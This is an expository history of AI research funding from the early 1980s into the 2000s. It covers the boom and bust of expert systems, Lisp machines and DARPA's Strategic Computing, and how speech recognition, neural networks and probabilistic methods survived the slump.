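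Reagan's rapid increase in military spending also made the money easier to get. Cooper helped plan that increase, and a request for a billion dollars over ten years was small by comparison. The program's promised military uses fit the administration's priorities. Nobody can say how much DARPA would have received if Japan had announced nothing.

### Britain, Europe and the American companies

Britain's response was more openly about Japan. In 1982, at the computer industry's request, the government set up a committee under John Alvey, a British Telecom executive. According to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986), its task was to work out the country's answer to the Fifth Generation. The committee reported that September, and ministers announced the Alvey Programme to Parliament on 28 April 1983, citing "the increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard, 1983).

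The program was to cost £350 million over five years. The government would pay about £200 million, covering all of the £50 million for universities and half of the £300 million for industry. Lord Avebury asked how much the Japanese were spending. Lord Trefgarne, for the government, replied that he had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report, but was sure the amount was "fairly substantial". Opposition speakers did not question the threat from Japan, but complained that ministers had taken eight months to respond and had offered less than the roughly £234 million the committee wanted from the government.

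Lord (Brian) Flowers, who had commissioned the Lighthill report, supported the program. In January 1984 he called the Alvey proposals "a direct response" to the Japanese plans and described himself as an enthusiast, though not an unqualified one (Hansard, 1984). In one of the first projects, Edinburgh's AI department worked with the electrical company GEC to automate the path from a design to a finished product.

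But only part of the £350 million went to reviving AI. Most of what had been AI came under "intelligent knowledge-based systems", one of the program's four areas. The others were software engineering, microchips and the ways people interact with computers. For the period of its current spending plans, the government also took its share from existing departmental budgets, so some of the money was not new. Even so, a member of the team that evaluated the program wrote in Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) that it was still Britain's largest joint program of industry and universities.

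ESPRIT, the European Community's research program in information technology, began with pilot projects. Lord Bessborough told the Lords in the same January debate that the main phases would start in 1984 and cost the equivalent of about $1.3 billion. The evidence that Japan prompted ESPRIT is weaker than it is for Alvey. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, attributes both programs to a wider belief that leadership in computing would soon matter more to a country than traditional manufacturing.

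American companies also organized without waiting for the government. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, had been warning company presidents about Japan. Partly in response, William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando early in 1982. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in which competing companies would share the cost of long-term research. Nineteen firms had joined when it opened in September 1983. The joining fee was $150,000, later raised to $1 million, and members then invested in the projects that interested them.

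MCC depended on private money, and many of its founding members were wary of the conditions that came with federal funds. Companies that did research together risked being sued for restricting competition, so Congress helped in 1984 by cutting the damages they could face by two-thirds.

The sources contradict each other on MCC's spending. Roland and Shiman give a total of $300 million over its first eight years, but Haigh says that a single project, Cyc, received more than $500 million to encode everyday knowledge for an AI program. Roland and Shiman also report a research budget of nearly $70 million in 1985, which makes $500 million for one project look too high but suggests that $300 million for the whole corporation may be too low.

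### Rivalry or commercial promise?

AI had shown commercial promise before Japan launched the Fifth Generation. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that Japanese scientists had been visiting Western laboratories for years and had concluded that AI could become a mass-market product. The Fifth Generation was therefore partly a response to American success. McCarthy, who distrusted most publicity about AI, agreed that expert systems had begun to produce results "that companies will pay money for". DARPA's plan also listed expert systems first among the advances it wanted to exploit. Without working programs, neither Japan nor DARPA would have had much of a case.

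Private investors mainly funded products that could be sold soon. They backed companies that sold expert systems, programming tools and Lisp machines, and one founder recalled about one new firm appearing each week. Long-term research attracted less interest. When Cooper and Kahn toured the country to discuss their program, university researchers were enthusiastic, but Cooper found most companies indifferent. His judgment was too harsh, since some of the industry was organizing its own long-term research through MCC at the time. But DARPA planned to spend $150 million on Strategic Computing in its third year, nearly twice the 1982 budget of Kahn's whole office, and no company was offering universities money on that scale.

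Most likely, commercial promise brought in the private money and made the public programs plausible, while fear of Japan made the public programs larger and quicker. This judgment rests on a few cases and is firmer for Britain than for the United States. British ministers gave foreign competition as their reason, and Britain had no military buildup on the American scale that could explain the spending instead.

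Rivalry does not always protect research. The United States competed with the Soviet Union throughout the 1960s and 1970s, yet its agencies stopped paying for machine translation of Russian, and DARPA cancelled its speech program. In 1981, however, a rival government was publicly committing to AI itself. Japan had already taken markets from American makers of cars, televisions and memory chips, so its plans were easy to believe. But it had no AI results to show when Reagan signed the appropriation, less than twenty months after ICOT opened. In this one case, a slowdown ended partly because another country appeared to be moving ahead, even though people who looked closely doubted that it was.

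### What the money was promised for

Members of Congress had told Cooper that a program of this size needed to produce clear benefits. Kahn resisted, wanting to strengthen research in general and let applications follow. He compared demands for specific results to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe in advance what they would find. Cooper, who had to get the program through Congress, successfully insisted on military applications and dated milestones.

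DARPA's October 1983 plan promised a vehicle that drove itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle would cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, find its way by landmarks, and report what it saw. DARPA estimated that this would take an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second, so the new one had to run at least 70 times as fast, on computers that nobody had yet built.

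In December 1984, a year after DARPA began spending the money, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, endorsed the program's military uses. Two members of its panel dissented. Robert Everett, president of the engineering company Mitre, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computers, doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA claimed. He feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not yet ripe.

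## Why did the 1980s boom collapse, and how long did the slump last?

Companies dropped expert systems in the late 1980s mainly because the programs cost too much to keep up to date. In the same years, makers of Lisp machines lost their customers to cheaper workstations, and DARPA moved money from AI to fast numerical computers. The slump that followed lasted from about six years to more than twenty, depending on what one counts.

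### What the expert-system companies sold

An expert system applies its rules through a general program called an *inference engine*. The simplest kind keeps a list of known facts. When the conditions of a rule match facts on the list, the engine applies the rule and adds a new fact, which may satisfy the conditions of another rule. It stops when no more rules apply.

The engine has no specialist knowledge, so it can be reused. Researchers at Stanford took the medical rules out of MYCIN and called the remainder EMYCIN. Such an empty program was called a *shell*. A company could write a shell once and sell it many times, with each customer's knowledge engineers supplying the rules. According to Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, start-ups also sold finished systems for particular jobs, consulting, and versions of Lisp and other AI programming languages.

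Almost every textbook on expert systems cited XCON, the system at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered DEC's VAX computers as collections of parts, and technical editors checked each order for combinations that would not work and wrote assembly instructions. The editors could not keep up, and attempts to automate the job with conventional programs had failed. XCON started from the customer's requirements and applied rules to add to the specification until it was complete. Accounts differ on whether its first version had 480 rules or about 750.

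Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. It puts the savings at $25 million a year. DEC claimed $40 million, but its figure also covered a related system, which may explain the gap. By either figure, XCON was a commercial success.

### Why the rules did not scale

By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their rules. Companies had bought expert systems to save on scarce specialists, but then had to hire new specialists to maintain them. Haigh writes that few firms could afford this, especially as a shortage of AI staff had driven up wages.

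DEC could afford its team of 59. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, they cost about $6 million a year, a fraction of the claimed savings. But DEC was applying one set of rules to tens of thousands of orders. At the same wage, a company whose system saved $500,000 a year would have spent all of it on five people.

Maintenance also gets harder as a system grows, because a new rule can interfere with any of the old ones. A system with 480 rules has about 115,000 pairs of rules that might conflict, and one with 4,800 rules has about 11.5 million. Most pairs never interact because designers divide the rules into groups, but somebody has to keep the groups separate. The rules also had to change as DEC's products changed. Middlesex University notes that XCON needed expensive rewriting to keep it working. A 1987 paper cited in DEC's own account, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, already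 discussed "the problems of a very large rulebase."

Writing the rules was slow. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, quotes their estimate that MYCIN took twenty person-years to produce 475 rules, or about 24 rules per person per year. At that rate, the 6,500 rules that DARPA wanted for its self-driving vehicle would have taken more than 270 person-years. This probably overstates the difficulty, because MYCIN's builders were inventing the method as they went. But the vehicle was only one of several planned applications.

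DARPA tried to remove the bottleneck by paying for a better shell. In 1984 it gave contracts of $1.3 million to IntelliCorp and $1.8 million to Teknowledge, two Californian start-ups that Edward Feigenbaum had helped found. Their products were meant to reason under uncertainty, explain their conclusions and serve almost any application. Researchers had built programs with some of these abilities, but nobody had combined them all.

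Neither company succeeded. Teknowledge's shell, ABE, was late and incomplete. The Navy and the Air Force used it for prototypes, but Teknowledge could not sell it commercially. IntelliCorp's researchers each improved their own part of the design, but the parts never fitted together. Both firms went back to writing custom software for individual clients. Teknowledge merged with another company in 1989, and the merged firm lost its stock market listing in 1993 because hardly anyone was trading its shares. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led the ABE project, wrote that year that the existing technology "had no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

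Cyc, a project at the industry consortium MCC to encode everyday knowledge, was a much larger attempt to scale up by writing more rules. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, expected that after about 2,000 person-years of work the system would know enough to learn the rest by reading. It never reached that point, partly because nobody could make a single knowledge base consistent. Cyc moved to a private company in 1994, as MCC was breaking up, and has since grown to 30 million rules.

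IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* argues instead that the market crashed because expert systems needed special hardware and could not compete with cheap desktop computers. That was true of some products. But Teknowledge also sold a $12,000 shell for the IBM personal computer, and it did not make the company rich. *ARPA and SCI* adds that the fast computers DARPA wanted did arrive, and expert systems still did not scale. The cost of writing and maintaining rules therefore looks like the more important cause.

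Some users may have done better than the companies selling the tools. A software industry veteran recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that in 1984 a United Airlines employee described a flight-pricing system, built entirely in-house, that brought in more than $100 million a year. Teknowledge's standard demonstration at the time used about 40 rules to choose a wine. The United account is one person's memory of another's claim, and the listener at first assumed the speaker had misspoken. If it is true, it fits the pattern at DEC, where the profit came from a large company's detailed knowledge of its business.

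Like expert systems, relational databases, which store records in linked tables, began as a bold idea that many people doubted. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with university connections sold the software. Both technologies won Turing Awards, computer science's highest honor. But the database companies thrived, and one of them, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

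According to Haigh, the difference is that most companies never learned to use expert-system software well. A database does the same job for a bank as for an airline, and customers fill it with records their clerks already keep. Buyers of an expert-system shell had to supply reasoning that their best people had never written down. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that hype and university start-ups do not lead to a crash if the product suits ordinary customers.

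### Lisp machines and Symbolics

Lisp programs constantly create and discard small pieces of data, and the computer has to check each piece's type while the program runs. Ordinary computers of about 1980 did this slowly. Lisp machines had custom processors designed for it, and two companies, of which Symbolics was the better known, grew out of MIT to sell them.

In *The Lisp Machine* (1991), Withington, a Symbolics engineer, gave three reasons why Lisp machines had fallen out of favor: many of the vendors had gone under, customers wanted standard products, and RISC processors, a new generation of general-purpose chips that used a small set of simple instructions, had become very fast. Withington nevertheless insisted that rumors of the Lisp machine's death were exaggerated.

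A lead based on special hardware can disappear quickly. Suppose a Lisp machine runs Lisp four times as fast as a general workstation of the same price. General workstations sell in large numbers, so their makers can afford frequent new designs. Speed for the same price doubles every eighteen months for workstations and every three years for Lisp machines. The Lisp machine's lead shrinks to a factor of two after three years and disappears after six, even though Lisp machines have become four times as fast.

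The pressure for standard products hurt software firms too. General Motors, a major investor in Teknowledge, wanted its expert systems written in C, a widely used general-purpose language. Teknowledge had written ABE in Lisp, and its DARPA contract did not let it spend money on a translation. DARPA had bought Lisp machines for its researchers just as the field was turning to workstations.

Symbolics's leaders saw the danger but could not agree on what to do. An executive who arrived in 1986 cut staff and research spending, and wanted to sell the software separately from the hardware and market it as broadly as the workstation maker Sun did. Co-founder Russell Noftsker wanted to concentrate on expensive machines for AI. The board tired of the argument and forced both out early in 1988.

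On 27 January 1993 Symbolics filed for protection under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a firm keep operating while it reorganizes. It later asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in its *Debtor's Motion to Dismiss* that "no useful purpose" would come of continuing the case or turning it into a liquidation. In 1995 a finance company bought the assets for about $535,000, and shareholders received nothing, according to Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies.

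### DARPA's money moves to fast computers

DARPA's computing budget came under pressure before the AI market fell, for a reason unrelated to AI. In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. Roland and Shiman report that the combined budget of DARPA's two computing offices fell from $244.5 million in January 1986 to $169.4 million by July. Strategic Computing, the program Congress had approved amid fears about Japan, never received the yearly amounts in its 1983 plan.

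| Fiscal year | Planned in 1983 ($ million) | Received ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68.2 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102.3 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |
| 1990 | 150 | under 100 |

Part of the shortfall in 1985 came from moving some microchip research to Reagan's missile defense program. The 1986 figure leaves out $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing center at Syracuse University.

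The deficit cuts did AI little harm. Strategic Computing's budget for parallel computers fell by more than a third during 1986, but its AI budget fell only about 8 percent and had more than recovered by 1987. The serious cuts to AI began in the fall of 1987, when Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over the office that ran most of the program. Schwartz thought machine intelligence was possible in principle, but that computers were too slow and the basic ideas were missing. He said more money would not supply those ideas.

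He gave contractors fifteen minutes or less to justify their funding. The office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990, while speech recognition, where researchers could show measurable progress, received more. The program's total budget peaked in 1988, so the table above does not show the cut to AI.

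The most visible project to be cut was the self-driving vehicle. On 5 November 1987 it passed its yearly demonstration near Denver, averaging 14 kilometers an hour against a target of 10 and steering around plastic trash cans in the road. The next day a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon called it "too much demo-driven" because the contractor, Martin Marietta, was looking for techniques that would pass the next test instead of combining the program's own research. On the panel's advice, DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle only as a test bed, which it also canceled in April 1988. The Army had never asked for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was painted white, huge and slow.

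In Drew McDermott's 1984 scenario for an AI winter, autonomous vehicles failed to roll. DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle did drive, and it met its yearly targets, but it was far from the speeds and cross-country distances that DARPA had promised in 1983. DARPA gave up the project when its managers no longer believed that meeting the yearly targets would lead to that performance.

The money went to parallel computers, which were improving fast. Stephen Squires, who ran that part of the program, set out to build a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second, and looked to problems in science and engineering to justify it. Other agencies joined in. For fiscal year 1992, the White House requested $638 million for high-performance computing across the government, $149 million more than the year before. Strategic Computing quietly ended on 30 June 1993, after spending about the announced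 $1 billion.

But the cut at DARPA, AI's most important public funder, lasted only about three years. Barry Boehm, who took over Schwartz's office in November 1989, had doubts about AI, but leading researchers persuaded him that the field's survival depended on DARPA. He restored the money that Schwartz had cut. The new projects were less ambitious. One, a planning tool called DART, helped organize the move of an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990.

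### The end of the Fifth Generation and Alvey

The Japanese government funded the Fifth Generation project for its full ten years, until 1992, whereas in McDermott's scenario it would get out of computing as soon as the project disappointed. Britain's Alvey Programme also ran its full five years, but the government did not renew it on the same scale. Neither country stopped its program midway, so these are better examples of funding not being renewed than of sudden withdrawal.

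The Fifth Generation did not give Japan the lead that Feigenbaum had warned about. Roland and Shiman credit it with strengthening Japan's computing infrastructure, but find that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. They do not attribute this entirely to Strategic Computing, since American chipmakers, software companies and the entertainment industry also contributed. According to *ARPA and SCI*, most Western evaluations call the Fifth Generation a failure or at least a poor investment.

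### How long the slump lasted

By the shortest common dating, the slump lasted from 1987 to 1993, the year Symbolics filed for bankruptcy and Strategic Computing closed. Other measures give very different results.

| Measure | High point | Low point | Recovery | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA computing office's AI and robotics budget | 1987 | 1989 | about 1990 | about 3 years |
| Attendance at the American AI association's yearly meeting | 5,334 in 1986 | 1,379 in 1993 | after 1993 | more than 7 years |
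| Turing Awards for AI | 1994 | none from 1995 to 2010 | 2011 | 16 years without an award |
| Combined attendance at AI conferences | 1986 | about 1999 | early 2010s | about 25 years |
| Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in English-language books | late 1980s | still falling in 2010 | after 2010 | more than 20 years |

Estimates of how long the slump lasted differ partly because they use different endpoints. The 1993 date marks when the failures stopped, whereas the conference figures show when the field regained its former size, which can happen much later.

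By the mid-1980s, the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had come to resemble a trade show, and many attendees were there to buy, sell or look for jobs. Attendance fell by 74 percent between 1986 and 1993, according to Huxiu, but paper submissions fell by only 36 percent. ConfIDent, a database of academic conferences, lists 817 submissions in *AAAI 1986* (2023) and 524 in *AAAI 1993* (2023). Researchers also seem to have left later than other attendees. In its 1990 proceedings, AAAI still reported "continuing growth of research activity" and more submissions, and it had appointed its largest program committee yet. Conference organizers tend to sound optimistic, but the larger committee gives their account some support.

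Turing Awards are a slow signal because they usually honor work that is many years old. Judea Pearl's 2011 award, which ended a sixteen-year gap in awards for AI, was for methods of reasoning with probabilities that he set out in a 1988 book. Some of the work that restored AI's standing therefore dates from the very start of the slump. The gap is most useful as evidence of other computer scientists' low opinion of the field.

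Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in books reflect the popularity of the term more than the amount of research. By 2010 the term appeared less than a third as often as at its peak and was still declining, while conference attendance had nearly recovered. Many researchers were avoiding the label. When Michael Wooldridge, chair of the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its program committee in 2011, few accepted, Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM. Business software firms had kept selling if-then rules throughout the 1990s as "business logic".

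The recovery was rapid once it came. Attendance at six of the largest AI conferences grew by 21 percent a year from 2011 to 2018, according to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*, enough to double in less than four years. At that rate, the 2018 attendance of 27,396 implies roughly 7,200 in 2011, not far above the 5,334 people who attended the AAAI meeting alone in 1986.

The slump in funding is best described separately for DARPA and for investors. DARPA's AI spending was down for about three years. Investors' enthusiasm for AI start-ups did not return to its 1980s scale until the 2010s, roughly 25 years later. The conference and book figures are closer to the investors' timeline, since both depend on fashion. None of these figures directly measures how much research was being done.

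All of them also describe the English-speaking world. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to a 2018 article by the historian Y. Shin that Haigh cites. The article's title links a "spring" of Korean AI research to Hangul, the Korean alphabet. Korean computing needed programs that could handle the language, and American companies had little reason to write them. This one case rules out a worldwide collapse, though it can't show how common such exceptions were. Haigh expects historians to revise the familiar story as they look beyond Britain and the United States.

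### Why it outlasted the cuts of the 1970s

Most of the earlier cuts lasted eight to ten years, and only the one in American machine translation lasted about twenty, by one count. The slump after 1987 also lasted about twenty years for investors, and it affected far more of the field.

In the 1970s, when one funder withdrew, another, such as IBM or Siemens, often had its own reasons to pay for the work. By 1987 the field had more funders, but they depended on one another. Investors backed start-ups because large companies were buying, and large companies were buying because XCON seemed to have shown that the idea worked. Teknowledge, for example, had General Motors as an investor and DARPA as a client. When the programs proved hard to maintain, the funders all found out at about the same time. Huxiu finds that this was the only time when money and people left AI together, though the claim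 about people fits conference visitors better than professors, who mostly stayed.

Foreign competition had also become a weaker argument for funding AI. Japan alarmed Washington even more in 1989 than in 1983, but the worry was now about memory chips and supercomputers, where Japanese firms were winning. This strengthened the case for funding high-performance computing but not AI. Japan had fallen further behind in AI, so it was no longer credible to claim that the United States was about to lose a race to build thinking machines. The Soviet Union was also collapsing, which weakened the military argument for AI.

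A third possibility is that no amount of money would have shortened the slump much, because the methods of the time had reached their limits. *ARPA and SCI* takes this view, arguing that an agency like DARPA can speed up a technology that is nearly ready but cannot force one that is not. The order of events gives this view some support. In the early 1980s, public money returned because of a Japanese plan, before there were any results. The investment frenzy of the 2010s came after a neural network easily won a leading image-recognition competition in 2012. Companies could see that the technology worked, and this time they had the data and computers to use it.

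## Which lines of research survived, and by what means?

Speech recognition, neural networks, probabilistic reasoning, rule-based business software and some work on self-driving vehicles survived the slump that began in 1987. Some of the people who funded this work wanted a product and others trusted a particular researcher, but few were funding AI as such.

### Speech recognition at IBM

IBM set up its speech group in early 1972 to create demand for computers. According to Jelinek's *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), the company feared that computers would soon be powerful enough for every purpose and its business would dry up, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a great deal of computing power. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, adds that IBM's mainframes faced growing competition from minicomputers. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist at Cornell,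 had asked a colleague at IBM for a summer job. By the end of that summer he was running the group, and he stayed until 1993.

The group began with "7 or 8" people, according to Speech Technology's *The Next Level For Speech*, and Jelinek recalls that only four of the early staff knew anything about speech. Neither source gives the group's budget. For comparison, DARPA's speech program cost $3 million a year.

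Few other Americans were attempting speech recognition as hard as IBM's. In 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC committee, published a letter comparing speech researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" who built elaborate systems and learned nothing certain from them. In the obituary *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman (2010) judges that the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report, because most companies and universities either kept to very small vocabularies or left the field. This is somewhat overstated, since DARPA started its speech program two years later. When DARPA dropped that program in 1976, IBM could carry on because it was paying its own researchers.

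IBM treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a recorded sound *A*, the system searched for the string of words *W* that maximized

*P(A | W) × P(W)*

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say those words.

The group estimated the first term with a *hidden Markov model*, which represents a word as a chain of states that follow its sounds. The word "table", for example, has states for T, EI, B and L. The speaker moves along the chain, and each state has a certain probability of producing each signal. IBM's system cut the recording into hundredths of a second and gave each slice one of 200 symbols. The states are "hidden" because the computer receives only the symbols and must work out which chain most probably produced them. The computer learned the probabilities from recorded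 speech, so nobody had to write rules for them.

The group estimated the second term by counting three-word sequences in a large collection of text. Suppose "they sent" occurs 500 times, "they sent two" 20 times and "they sent too" once. The estimated probability of "two" after "they sent" is then 4 percent, and that of "too" is 0.2 percent. The words sound the same, so the system would choose "two". A sequence that never occurred in the text would have a probability of zero, and the system could never recognize it. The group therefore blended in the frequencies of word pairs and single words.

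A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences, so the method needed a great deal of text. IBM got most of it from legal documents, about 100 million words that the company had transcribed into machine-readable form while defending itself against antitrust suits.

By 1984 the system could transcribe sentences that people read aloud, if they paused between words and had first trained it on their own voices. Jelinek says it ran in nearly real time on special processors, so Haigh's account of overnight processing may refer to a different version.

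From the mid-1980s Jelinek tried to cut the group's costs by sharing text and dictionaries with outsiders. In 1987 he visited Jacob Schwartz, the DARPA manager who cut spending on expert systems, and asked for a large public collection of American text. Schwartz immediately gave the job to Charles Wayne, who ran DARPA's new speech program. This led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. Wayne's program already scored its contractors automatically on the same tests. Some researchers complained that they felt back in kindergarten, but Liberman credits the scores with showing the gradual progress that justified stable funding for decades. But the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of *Funding a Revolution*, notes that this kind of testing may have narrowed the range of approaches researchers tried.

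IBM extended the method to translation in 1987. The group treated every French sentence as if it had started as an English one, and searched for the English sentence most likely to have produced it. The examples came from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which were kept in both languages. In March 1988 an anonymous reviewer for a leading conference rejected the first results, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science". In 1991 DARPA nevertheless included the group in a new three-year translation program, along with Dragon Systems, according to Language Industry Monitor's *DARPA’s MT Thrust* (1992).

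IBM had no clear plan to sell the translation system. Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992) reported that when a colleague asked Robert Mercer, one of the project's leaders, how he would deal with the system's 15 percent error rate, he replied that he did not know whether machine translation would succeed. In 1993 Mercer and Peter Brown left for a hedge fund, which eventually employed at least ten former members of the speech group. By then IBM had donated its matched French and English text to a public collection, so other researchers could continue the work.

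Speech researchers who depended on other companies were less secure. James and Janet Baker, who had used hidden Markov models at Carnegie Mellon and then at IBM, grew impatient because IBM was slow to sell anything, and left in 1979 for a subsidiary of Exxon. Exxon quit the speech business less than three years later. The Bakers founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and kept it going with custom projects, government contracts and simpler products until 1997, when they launched a dictation program that recognized continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

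### The perceptron dispute

Neural networks fell out of favor long before the 1987 crash. The usual explanation is Minsky and Papert's 1969 book on the limits of networks with a single layer of weights. For example, a unit that fires when a weighted sum of its two on-off inputs exceeds a threshold cannot be made to fire only when exactly one input is on.

- It must not fire when both inputs are off, so *t* is at least 0.
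- It must fire when either input is on alone, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*.
- Then *a + b* is greater than 2*t*, and therefore greater than *t*, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

No choice of weights avoids this, but adding an intermediate layer does. One unit in that layer fires when at least one input is on, another fires when both are on, and the output unit fires when only the first of these two does.

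Minsky and Papert proved theorems about a wider class of machine, in which fixed detectors, each connected to part of an image, fed a single layer of adjustable weights. They showed that such a machine cannot compute whether the number of lit points is odd or even unless at least one detector is connected to every point. Researchers already knew that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but nobody had a good method for training them.

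Researchers still disagree about how much harm Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* did. Bernard Widrow, who built similar networks at Stanford, complained that it defined perceptrons too narrowly. In a 1971 report to funders, Minsky and Papert went beyond their proofs and said they believed networks with an intermediate layer could do little more than simple ones, although they admitted that almost nothing was known about networks with such a layer. In 1988 they blamed the decline on the lack of a better learning rule. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, call the book "partially responsible" for the fall in funding. That seems fair, because the field would have struggled to answer its critics without a way to train larger networks, even if the book had been less harsh.

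Neural networks were already in disrepute by 1972, when Geoffrey Hinton began graduate work in AI at Edinburgh, according to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM. Elaine Rich's AI textbook, published in 1983 at the height of the boom, gave them two sentences, which said that attempts to build learning programs from random networks had not succeeded.

Research on pattern recognition and neural networks continued in other departments. Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who finds that pattern recognition had long had its own research community, much of it in engineering schools. Psychologists also used neural networks to model the mind. One of them, David Rumelhart, was the first author of the 1986 *Nature* article that made backpropagation widely known, which he wrote with Hinton and Ronald Williams. Several other groups developed similar ideas at about the same time.

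Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error, starting at the output and moving back through the layers. A simplified example has one input, one intermediate unit and one output, and omits the curved functions that real units apply. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 2, so the output is 1. If the correct output is 0, the error is 1. A small change in the first weight affects the output through the second weight, so the first weight's contribution is 1 × 2 = 2. The second weight multiplies the intermediate unit's value of 0.5, so its contribution is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Subtracting a tenth of each contribution changes the weights to 0.3 and 1.95 and reduces the output to 0.585. Repeating this over many examples trains all the layers together.

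### Neural networks through the slump

Money for neural networks grew just as the expert-system market was failing. DARPA paid for a study in 1987, began a two-year exploratory program in 1988 and then extended it to eight years in total. In the program's tests on speech, sonar and military target recognition, networks clearly outperformed other methods. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Feb. 15, 1988*, a note on a magazine article of that date, also mentions hundreds of new neural-network firms, though it describes them as the end of the AI boom.

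Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, produced the best-known application. In the mid-1980s its researchers began training neural networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to sort mail by ZIP code. Yann LeCun's design, the *convolutional network*, applied the same small set of weights across the image, so that the network could recognize a pattern learned in one place when it appeared in another. Yoshua Bengio, then a postdoctoral researcher, also worked on the system. NCR, Bell Labs' commercial partner, built the technology into its check-reading machines in 1996.

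Despite this success, researchers in the 1990s turned to other statistical methods, especially the *support vector machine*, which separates categories by the widest possible margin and came with mathematical guarantees that neural networks lacked. Alspector and Dietterich trace the theory behind this method partly to DARPA's neural network program. DARPA's funding for networks then dipped until a new program began in 2009. In the meantime, the main neural network groups were Hinton's in Toronto, Bengio's in Montreal, LeCun's at New York University and Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Lugano, Switzerland.

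Hinton had moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto in 1987, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' work on missile defense. Another reason, he told CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, was that it had offered him a fellowship. CIFAR is a nonprofit funded mostly by governments. Canada's science and engineering research council also supported him (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*).

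In 2004 Hinton, Bengio and others asked CIFAR for a program. About 15 researchers, including biologists and engineers, met in a Vancouver hotel with Mel Silverman, who advised CIFAR on which programs to support. Silverman was a physician, not a computer scientist, and noticed that the others fell silent when Hinton spoke. CIFAR gave the group about $10 million over ten years, roughly a hundredth of what Strategic Computing had spent in a similar period.

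The program, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, mainly connected people who already had university posts. LeCun and Andrew Ng joined. The first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants. Hinton told the University of Toronto that small, unofficial meetings before an annual conference in Vancouver were especially valuable because members discussed unpublished ideas. Universities in three countries were also paying for the researchers' salaries and laboratories, so CIFAR was probably the most deliberate backer of neural networks at the time, but not almost the only one, as is often said.

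### Probability, rules and robot vehicles

Judea Pearl, an established expert on heuristic search at the University of California, Los Angeles, changed mainstream AI from within. In the 1980s he began to rebuild AI's reasoning on probability. Early symbolic programs treated statements as either true or false. Some expert systems attached estimates of confidence to their conclusions, but calculated them from arbitrary rules.

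Pearl's *Bayesian networks* connect possible causes to observations and update the probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose 1 percent of a factory's machines have a fault, and a warning light comes on in 90 percent of faulty machines and 5 percent of sound ones. When the light comes on, the probability of a fault rises from 1 percent to about 15 percent. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million possible combinations, each with its own probability, but if each variable depends directly on no more than three others, a network needs at most 160 numbers to represent them all.

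Research on probabilistic methods needed no special computers, and Haigh names no particular sponsor for it. It spread through Pearl's 1988 book and, from 1995, through Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which soon became the standard. Later work found sponsors. Daphne Koller recalls in Alspector and Dietterich that as a young professor at Stanford she persuaded a DARPA manager to support probabilistic methods in a program built mainly on logic. In 1993 researchers at Microsoft began a project that used Bayesian networks to guess when people needed help with software, which became the basis of the assistant in Office 97. Some of the researchers had done related work for NASA as students.

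Rule-based methods survived in ordinary business software, where they had customers. Some products were sold as "business logic", and Haigh notes that rules also became central to network security. Some users started to call expert systems "knowledge-based systems", a less boastful name. A 1997 review estimated the North American market for expert systems at about $250 million a year, with more than 12,000 stand-alone systems in use. Trilogy, a newer firm, drew directly on XCON, which one of its founders had learned about at Stanford, and used similar methods in marketing software.

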